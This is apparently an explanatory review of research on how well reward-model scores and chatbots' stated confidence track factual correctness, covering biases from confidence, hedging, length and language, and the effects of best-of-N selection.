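On general knowledge, 94% of the answers that scored above 0.9 were right, but only 224 of the 1,024 answers scored that high. A chatbot that showed only these answers would have a coverage of 22%. Coverage would be higher with the easy questions that PPE leaves out.

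Scores above 0.9 were misleadingly high for graduate-level science. Only about 37 of the 49 answers with such scores were right, or roughly 76%, and the whole 95% confidence interval (about 62% to 85%) is below 90%. A physics student and a history student could therefore see the same score on answers with quite different chances of being right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the problem to missing knowledge. In their view, a 27-billion-parameter model lacks the knowledge that graduate-level questions require, and a model that reads code without running it can't predict every failed test. Fitting the curve on answers from the right domain can improve calibration but can't supply the missing knowledge. With 100 such answers, the ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.075 on GPQA and from 0.142 to 0.090 on code.

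### Reward scores and a chatbot's own confidence

A chatbot can also rate its own answers, which avoids running a second network. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, trained three small language models to do this without labelled answers. For each question, the model writes several answers and first estimates its confidence in each as the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The training target for an answer is the total confidence of all answers that reach the same conclusion, divided by the total confidence of all the answers to that question.

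For example, suppose three of four attempts answer "Paris", with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one answers "Lyon" with 0.6. The target for "Paris" is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. This works when wrong answers tend to differ. A model that makes the same factual mistake every time would learn to be confident in that mistake.

Huang and colleagues chose the best of 16 answers in two ways, once using the new confidence and once using a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were right. ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, is the closest to factual question answering.

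| Answering model | Test | Chosen by reward model | Chosen by own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MathQA | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Object counting | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MathQA | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Object counting | 76.6 | 76.4 |

Each method wins three times, and most of the differences are under one percentage point. But neither reward model was trained on human preferences. The one for Llama judges whole solutions by their outcome, and the one for Qwen checks each step, so both are closer to verifiers. The comparison also covers only choosing among 16 answers. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the reward models' calibration, and they point out that reward scores are often unbounded, which makes it hard to set one threshold for all questions.

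A chatbot's own confidence needs checking as much as a reward score does. Before training, Qwen's confidence had an ECE of 87% on school mathematics problems, where its accuracy was 89%, so it must have given very low confidence to answers that were mostly right. On ARC-Challenge, training reduced Qwen's ECE from 55% to 10% and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.78. Llama was already fairly well calibrated there, and its ECE changed only from 7% to 6%.

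*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes reward models trained on preferences, but tests them only on mathematics. The test, RewardMATH, offers one right solution and nine wrong ones for each problem, so random choice gets 10%. The paper measures confidence as the average probability that a Qwen2.5 model gives to the tokens of the final answer. Using this measure, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the right solution 27% of the time and the 32-billion version 40%. Among the preference-trained models, ArmoRM got 21%, Skywork-Reward-Llama3.1-8B 22% and InternLM2-7B-Reward 37%.

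Other models wrote the solutions, so this measures the chatbot's confidence in their work rather than its own. The result still suggests that a language model's token probabilities can rank answers at least as well as some reward scores. Asking the 7-billion-parameter version whether a solution was correct worked less well, at 17%, so the method of measuring confidence also matters.

Several researchers have tested confidence on short factual questions. They most often use TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with reference answers. The table shows results from three of these tests.

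| Source | What gives the probability | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* | DeepSeek, stating a confidence with its answer | 0.956 | 0.029 |
| The same | DeepSeek, probability that its answer is true | 0.920 | 0.133 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet, stating a confidence with its answer | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet, probability that its answer is true | 0.959 | 0.075 |
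| *Know When You're Wrong* | Four open models' own confidence | 0.775–0.859 | 0.181–0.411 |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | Verifier, averaged over eight answering models | 0.901 | 0.023 |

The results in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) look excellent, but they come from only 99 questions per model. DeepSeek got 91% of them right, so its AUROC depends on about nine wrong answers. When asked separately whether its answers were true, it was underconfident, giving them an average probability of 0.78. The open models in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) ranked their answers fairly well but were badly calibrated. The verifier in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, did well on both ranking and calibration.

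Even short trivia answers are hard to label automatically. *ECUASₙ* (2026) reports that automatic comparison with TriviaQA's reference answers often gave the wrong label. A correct answer given with high confidence but spelled unexpectedly could then count as a high-confidence error, making any of these methods look worse.

High stated confidence is also weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is correct. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used the confidence prompt from the original SimpleQA benchmark and found that models from different developers consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model said it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, which added little to what it had already said.

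None of these tests on short factual questions includes a preference-trained reward model. The closest is in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), which used ArmoRM to choose among several answers to each of 500 TriviaQA questions. The experiment counts how many of the chosen answers are correct. This measures how well ArmoRM ranks answers to the same question, but a correctly chosen answer can still have a badly calibrated score.

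The AUROCs of about 0.9 on TriviaQA aren't comparable with the reward model's 0.708 on PPE, so they don't show that a chatbot's own confidence is better. PPE leaves out most questions that a chatbot nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. An ordinary quiz includes those questions, so a method can raise its AUROC just by recognising which ones are easy. A fair test would use both methods to score the same answers to the same factual questions.

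### Rewards for long factual answers

For answers several paragraphs long, some developers replace the single reward score with a calculation based on the answer's separate claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined the rewards used in five methods for training chatbots to be more factual. Most of these rewards are formulas based on fact checks, so they might seem to track truth more reliably than human preference does.

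| Method | What the reward favours |
|---|---|
| FLAME | A high share of claims that evidence supports |
| FactAlign | Many supported claims and few unsupported ones |
| KnowRL | The required format, a right answer, and refusing over being wrong |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance |
| FAITH | Matching a short reference answer, or refusing when the model lacks the knowledge |

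Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and then scored the resulting answers with the different rewards, adjusting for length. They left out FAITH's answers, most of which were a single word. If all the rewards measured factuality, they should roughly agree on which answers are best.

FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards scored FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, but none of the factuality benchmarks did. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest only because all the others failed its format check. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards give more credit for length, format or brevity than for the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

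FactGRPO shows how this can happen. If an answer makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T).

The result lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but an answer whose only claim is right gets 0.5, while an answer with nine right claims gets 0.9. The formula also counts supported claims that don't answer the question.

One prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The chatbot said it might not have information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and named some famous designers. The factual part of the reward was 0.93, which is what 13 supported claims out of 13 would give. An automatic relevance judge gave the answer zero, but relevance could have added at most 0.1 to the total.

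True but irrelevant claims occurred in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with FactGRPO, and biographies with more of them received higher rewards on average. These claims were about as common in the long answers from the other methods, so training with this reward may not have caused them. The effect on a student is the same either way, because an answer that doesn't address the question can get a high score.

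The benchmarks have similar weaknesses, which makes them hard to calibrate against. Amatya and colleagues used the checker VeriScore, which extracts claims and looks for support in web search results. It found support for 35% of the untrained model's biography claims, but only 14% when they accepted only the person's Wikipedia article as evidence.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all the biography claims, the true share supported by the web results would be about 57% instead of 35%. A well-calibrated score for single claims would then look overconfident by more than 20 percentage points because of faulty labels.

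Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, used human labels for each sentence instead. They collected 8,648 answers to everyday questions from Tencent's search engine in China, along with the documents the answers drew on. Annotators first marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents, then whether it was true.

The two judgments can differ. In an example from the paper, a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and the chatbot answers that George Orwell wrote it in 1949. The paper counts the answer as wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948. A model that checks only for agreement with the document could easily miss this error.

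Ma and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on these labels and tested how well the models found wrong sentences. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the wrong sentences and flags few correct ones.

| Training | F1 for wrong sentences |
|---|---|
| One correctness score for the whole answer | 0.256 |
| A label for each sentence | 0.319 |
| Agreement with documents, then reasoning, then correctness | 0.338 |
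| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

About 12% of the test sentences were wrong, so marking every sentence as wrong would get an F1 of 0.22. The model that gives one score to a whole answer did only slightly better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model because it had to give every sentence in an answer the same score, but a student given a single number for a long answer faces the same problem.

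The best model's result is still low. If its precision and recall were equal, it would catch about a third of the wrong sentences, and about two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. Ma and colleagues tested whether the models could find errors but didn't measure calibration.

Even well-calibrated scores for single claims must be combined to score a whole answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to score each claim between 0 and 1 and uses the average as the reward for the answer. If those scores were calibrated for correctness, an average of 0.9 would mean that about 90% of the claims are right, not that the whole answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors.

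Multiplying the claims' probabilities instead can be just as misleading, because errors are not independent. Answers in the Tencent data average about 11 sentences, and 87% of sentences are correct. If errors were independent, only about 22% of answers would be entirely correct, but Ma and colleagues report that most were. A developer who wants a probability for the whole answer would need to fit it on whole-answer labels.

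## Experiments that change an answer's stated confidence, length or language

In the example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer scored 4.47 and a longer version of it scored 4.66. Both wrongly name entanglement, so correctness can't explain the difference. Researchers have run similar comparisons on thousands of answers, changing one feature such as length while keeping the content fixed. If the score changes, it depends on something other than correctness. These comparisons don't show how much this harms calibration, because a feature such as confident wording may be more common in correct answers.

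### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added confidence statements to the roughly 3,000 answer pairs in RewardBench. They placed a prompt before each question that asked for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each answer. They drew high confidence scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3.

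The table shows how often each version scored higher. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model, while Tulu-2 DPO is a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its reward for an answer is based on how much more probable that training made the answer.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer v worse answer, no confidence stated | 2,737 v 231 | 2,240 v 745 |
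| Better answer, high v low confidence | 2,884 v 89 | 1,780 v 1,205 |
| Worse answer, high v low confidence | 2,598 v 374 | 1,755 v 1,222 |
| Worse answer with high v better answer with low confidence | 1,754 v 1,198 | 1,063 v 1,922 |

The result in the second row is acceptable in itself, since a good answer deserves high confidence. The third row shows a problem, because ArmoRM gave the worse answers a higher score when they stated high confidence in 87% of comparisons. In the last row, it chose the worse answer 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither answer stated a confidence. The effect on Tulu-2 DPO was much weaker, and its error rate rose from 25% to 36%.

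The worse answer in a RewardBench pair isn't always factually wrong, so these counts don't measure how often confidence hides a factual error. They also depend on the prompt to state a confidence. When Leng and colleagues left it out and only appended the confidence lines, ArmoRM chose the worse answer with high confidence in 322 pairs and the better answer with low confidence in 2,652. When the same worse answer appeared with high and low confidence, ArmoRM's choices were almost evenly split, 1,510 to 1,358. The large effect therefore applies mainly to chatbots that developers instruct to state a confidence. But some models kept a strong bias without the prompt. Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture still scored worse answers higher with high confidence in 2,539 comparisons and with low confidence in 385.

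### Hedged wording

More chatbots hedge than state their confidence as a number. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models' scores for direct answers ("The answer is...") with their scores for the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They used four benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and PlausibleQA, which has factual questions with plausible wrong answers. In their view, a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

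When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a direct wrong answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 27 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested on single answers. On MMLU, it scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 46% of the time. When both versions of an answer were wrong, it scored the direct one higher in about 98% of cases on MMLU and 92% on PlausibleQA. Scoring the hedged wrong answer higher would serve a student better, particularly if confident wording makes the error more convincing.

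A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI did better on PlausibleQA. Fein and colleagues compared its scores for direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. It scored the direct version higher 85% of the time on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 24% of the time where it had ranked them wrongly, so its response to hedging depended partly on whether it could identify the correct answer. On the other three benchmarks, it scored the direct version higher at least 82% of the time even when it had ranked the plain answers wrongly.

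### Repairing the response to confidence

Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining the models:

1. They ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through the reward model and recorded its internal state at the end of each answer.
2. They subtracted the average state for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, which gives a direction that represents hedging.
3. For new answers, they removed the part of the internal state that lies along this direction before the last layer computed the score.

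The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model, to less than 2 points. For two of the five models it became a small bonus. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. But the repair also lowered one Skywork model's average score for preferred answers on that benchmark from 4.20 to 3.30, so a developer who had fitted a Platt curve to the old scores would have to refit it.

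Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model instead. Their method, PPO-M, takes an existing reward model and fine-tunes it with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)),

where "high" and "low" are the confidence levels appended to the answer. The first term rewards high confidence on the better answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the worse one. Neither requires labels for truth, so the model learns to match confidence to annotators' preference, which may differ from correctness.

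They fine-tuned Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture this way. Before fine-tuning, with the confidence prompt in place, the model scored the worse answer higher with high confidence in 2,785 comparisons and higher with low confidence in 177. After fine-tuning, the counts were 1,127 and 1,855. Accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed. The model was still biased toward high confidence, though less than before. It chose the worse answer in 535 pairs when neither answer stated a confidence, and in 923 when the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence.

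A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward while the chatbot trains. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and computes

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the score without the statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the chatbot states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.4 at 0.2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2.

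This formula has two weaknesses for teaching calibration. The adjustment is linear in s, so the best strategy is always to state 0 or 1, even for a chatbot that is only 70% sure its answer will score above average. Under the Brier score, its best choice would be 0.7. The running average also pools scores from all questions, although preference training leaves the level of scores for each question arbitrary. If all the answers to a question score high, the formula rewards confidence in the wrong ones too.

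### Effect on the chatbot's own confidence

Leng and colleagues used these methods to train chatbots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. They asked the chatbots to answer questions and state their confidence. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) when it answered without written reasoning. The figures describe the chatbot's stated confidence, not the reward scores.

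| Training | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.589 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

Comparing PPO-M with the row above it is the clearest test of the reward model's bias, because the two use the same training prompts and differ only in the reward model. With the original reward model, the chatbot's confidence on SciQ was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The repaired reward model improved the calibration and discrimination of the chatbot's confidence on both benchmarks.

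The benefit over ordinary PPO is less clear. Both new methods reduced ECE, but on SciQ they also reduced AUROC. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest ECE, but at 0.349 it was still very high, and its AUROC was slightly below chance. The model had become less overconfident on average, but its stated confidence was no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Mistral 7B is an even more extreme case. After PPO-M, its ECE on SciQ was only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Since 89% of its answers were right, it would have scored about as well on both measures by stating 89% confidence every time.

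A version of the PPO-M loss for chatbots trained directly on preference pairs improved discrimination more, raising Mistral's AUROC on all six benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.623 and ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Some of the drop in ECE came from the additional training data, because ordinary training on the same pairs lowered ECE to 0.212.

### Length and style

Changing an answer's length means rewriting it, unlike appending a line, which leaves the rest intact. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems whose final answers they could check. They had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then tested how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one of about 184 words.

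A DeBERTa reward model from 2023 chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long, so it favored long solutions. The newer models had the opposite bias. When the correct solution was long instead of short, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.2% to 56.2% for the Allen Institute model. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers from the training data and may have overcorrected. Adding a length penalty could therefore make a newer model worse.

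But the longer solutions may have differed in other ways, because a language model asked to expand an answer can change its tone or layout, or introduce a mistake. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how such side effects can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a reward for starting with a consonant.

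Their solution is to rewrite twice. They had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it started with a vowel again, then compared the two rewrites. Both were free of typos and both scored −5.6, so the first letter had no effect. In general, the estimated effect of a feature is the average of

score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it.

Comparing two rewrites cancels the side effects of rewriting if they are about the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, expanding an answer may introduce errors that shortening it again doesn't remove.

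When Reber and colleagues applied this to several leading reward models of the time, they found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had shown. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. Fein and colleagues compared originals with single rewrites, so the rewriting itself could also have caused part of the drop in their experiment.

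Huang, Qiu and colleagues (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2025) correct for length without rewriting the answers. They fit a smooth curve that gives the average score at each length, then subtract the curve's value from each answer's score. If answers of 2,000 characters average 3 and answers of 500 characters average 1, the longer answers lose two more points. Across 33 reward models, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 in absolute value, and RewardBench scores rose by an average of up to 3.11 points, depending on the version of the method.

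Huang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean removing a bias. Their method doesn't use correctness labels, and they don't report whether the corrected scores match the share of correct answers. Like any change to the scores, the correction would have to be made before fitting a conversion to probabilities.

Other aspects of style have smaller effects. Fein and colleagues measured how closely an answer resembled the writing of ten language models. This resemblance had an average correlation with reward of about 0.1, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models' styles. Two chatbots could therefore get somewhat different scores for equally correct answers.

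Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored agreement with it higher in 24% to 63% of cases. For example, if entanglement is the wrong answer, a student who writes "I think it's entanglement" could raise its score. Removing a single direction, as was done for hedging, didn't solve this problem, because it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions or had other drawbacks.

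### Language

Translating an answer keeps its content but changes nearly every word. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to study how a reward model behaves on text unlike its training data. They measured how often a small DeBERTa model chose the summary that people preferred from each pair. They translated the prompts (which contained the texts to summarise), the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

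| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Assuming all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 87% in English and 86% with translated answers, even though it made clearly more mistakes with the translated answers. When only the prompts were translated, average confidence fell to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, and calibration improved.

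LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so confidence was most misleading on slightly altered answers. When they changed many, confidence fell enough to make calibration better than on the original text. Changing the prompts had little effect, even when the prompts were completely random, which suggests that the model judged the summaries largely without using the source text. A model that largely ignored the question in factual question answering could give a high score to a fluent answer to a different question.

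This is early evidence from one small model on summaries in three European languages. *M-RewardBench* (2024) later extended *RewardBench* to more than 20 other languages. On its difficult chat questions, the ten best models scored 5.96% lower on average than in English. But both studies compare two answers in the same language, so any bonus that a language adds to both scores cancels out.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared four reward models' scores for professional translations of individual answers across 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores for the same content, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and share of web pages. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and English had the lowest average.

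An answer's language had a large effect on whether it passed a fixed threshold. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that about half of all answers passed. On safety questions, one Skywork reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. One poor answer, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Applying σ to these scores and reading the results as probabilities would give 0.01 and 0.97 for the same content.

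Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher where the underlying language model found the text less predictable, but predictability didn't fully explain the differences between languages. A developer could fit a separate score conversion for each language, but the system would then have to recognise the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a standard detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English threshold to those prompts raised the overall acceptance rate from 50% to 75%. They present this as a way to attack a safety filter, but the same error could occur when bilingual students mix languages in ordinary conversation.

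### When a bias harms calibration

A score that moves when only the wording changes is biased, but it can still be well calibrated on real answers. Suppose a reward model ignores content and gives 0.9 to every confident answer and 0.5 to every hedged one. The table shows invented results for two subjects with 100 answers each.

| | History | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that are correct | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
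| Hedged answers that are correct | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.250 |
| Brier score if every answer gets 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Rewriting a hedged answer as a confident one raises its score by 0.4 in both subjects, so the experiments described above would find the same bias in each. But the scores are perfectly calibrated in history, where the chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong. In chemistry, its wording is unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and the same scores are off by 0.2. Giving every answer a score of 0.7 would remove the bias and help the chemistry students, but the history students would lose useful information.

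Calibration on history questions is also easily lost. If the developer instructs the chatbot to sound confident in every answer, all 100 history answers get a score of 0.9, but only 70 are correct.

The damage from favoring a feature therefore depends on how closely it tracks correctness in the answers that students see. For stated confidence, this varies greatly between chatbots. In the table of results for Llama 3 8B, confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.65, which is closer to the chemistry case. DeepSeek's stated confidence on TriviaQA, described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.956, although on only 99 questions. A reward model that favored high confidence would do much less damage on DeepSeek's answers, and might even rank them better.

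An answer's length can also indicate its quality. On RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, although Huang and colleagues assume that quality doesn't depend on length. Their correction worked best when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which more than removes the bias and so favors short answers. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may therefore come from the benchmark's better answers tending to be shorter. The same correction could make the ranking worse on questions where the correct answer needs a long explanation.

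The language bias probably makes calibration worse in most cases. Language models tend to perform worse in languages with less text on the web, so answers in those languages are likely to be wrong more often, yet reward models give them higher scores. For both reasons, a conversion from scores to probabilities fitted on English answers would overstate the chance that a Hindi answer is correct.

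## What happens when the score is used to choose or train answers

A developer fits a conversion from scores to probabilities on one set of labelled answers, and the probabilities are right only for similar answers. Using the score changes which answers students see. Best-of-N shows them only the highest-scoring answers, and training against the score makes the chatbot write answers that score higher. Students may also ask harder questions than the developer collected, or the developer may switch to a different chatbot. Any of these changes can make a well-calibrated score misleading, even though the reward model stays the same.

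### Choosing the best of several answers

Suppose half of the students' questions are easy and half are hard. The chatbot answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and 10% of the hard ones. The reward model scores each answer either high or low. On both kinds of question, it gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions with one answer each (all figures are invented).

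| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring correct answers | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| High-scoring wrong answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of high-scoring answers that are correct | 97% | 31% | 80% |

Answers with a high score have an 80% chance of being correct, and answers with a low score have a 20% chance. Converting the scores to 0.8 and 0.2 gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

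Now the system writes eight answers to each question and shows one with a high score, choosing at random if there are several.

1. On an easy question, each answer has a 74% chance of a high score. The chance that none of the eight gets one is 0.26⁸, or about 0.00002, so practically all 500 easy questions end with a high-scoring answer.
2. On a hard question, each answer has a 26% chance of a high score. The chance that none gets one is 0.74⁸, or about 0.09, so about 455 of the 500 hard questions end with a high-scoring answer.
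3. About 97% of the 500 answers to easy questions are correct, which is 486, and about 31% of the 455 answers to hard questions are correct, which is 140.
4. In total, 626 of the 955 high-scoring answers are correct, or about 66%.

When the score is used to choose among eight answers, a high-scoring answer is still correct 97% of the time on easy questions and 31% of the time on hard ones. But the share of high scores that come from hard questions rises from 26% to 48%, because the chatbot gets eight chances to produce a wrong answer that scores high.

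Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for any number of answers. If a is the chance that an answer is both correct and high-scoring, and s is the chance that it is high-scoring, the probability of showing a correct, high-scoring answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Applying this to both kinds of question gives the following results.

| N | Shown answers that are correct | High scores from hard questions | High-scoring shown answers that are correct |
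|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 80% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 60% | 41% | 70% |
| 8 | 63% | 48% | 66% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% | 64% |

Best-of-8 selection raises the share of correct answers students get from 50% to 63%, so it is worth doing. But the probability shown next to the answer is still 0.8, which is too high. Accuracy also stops improving at about 64%, however many answers the chatbot writes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same kind of ceiling for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, with experiments on code.

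The developer can correct the average by fitting the conversion on answers the system has selected, which would turn a high score into 0.66. Counting the high scores among the eight answers would help even more. The count averages about six on easy questions and two on hard ones, so it indicates which kind the student has probably asked.

The raw score of a selected answer also tends to be too high. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 1.42 on average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and shows that it grows with the number of answers but shrinks when more of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. A conversion fitted on single answers partly corrects for it, because very high scores in the fitting data are also often too high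 by chance.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that answers found after many attempts are less trustworthy. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a language model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution. Human experts who rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions rejected 28% of those that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions rejected only 24% and 13% of the last group, so a developer who relied on them would have missed many of the solutions the experts rejected.

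Choosing the answer with the highest score can be less accurate than a simpler method. Iyengar used a score that combines many weak verifiers to choose among answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On mathematics problems, the chosen answers were correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, they were correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

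### Harder questions

Harder questions lower the base rate of correct answers, so an answer with a given score is less likely to be correct. Suppose a converted score of 0.70 is calibrated when half of all answers are correct. Its odds, 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, then equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among correct answers than among wrong ones. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to correct the score for a new base rate, as it does for a verifier's score.

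If only 17% of answers on a harder set are correct, the base-rate odds are 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205. The new odds are 0.205 × 2.33 = 0.478, which gives a probability of 0.478 / 1.478, or about 0.32, so a student who sees 0.70 would believe an answer that is probably wrong.

With a Platt curve, the developer could correct for this by subtracting 1.59 from the parameter b, without changing a. The developer needs only the new base rate, so a small labelled sample would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same on hard questions, which may be too optimistic.

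Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested language models that write out their reasoning and then judge an answer correct or incorrect. The test set included 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and mathematics and reasoning problems. The models accepted fewer of the correct answers on harder questions, but their rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

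In the example, the ratio of 2.33 could come from a judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge accepts only 50% of correct answers on the harder set, the probability falls to 0.25 instead of 0.32. Correcting only for the base rate would then still leave the score overconfident. Zhou and colleagues measured verdicts rather than reward scores, so the size of this effect could be quite different for reward models.

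### A different answering model

A better chatbot raises the base rate of correct answers, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones.

Iyengar found a similar pattern in the scores of 19 reward models on mathematics problems. For 16 of them, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models. The reward models had apparently scored both right and wrong answers from the larger model higher, which a separate threshold can correct.

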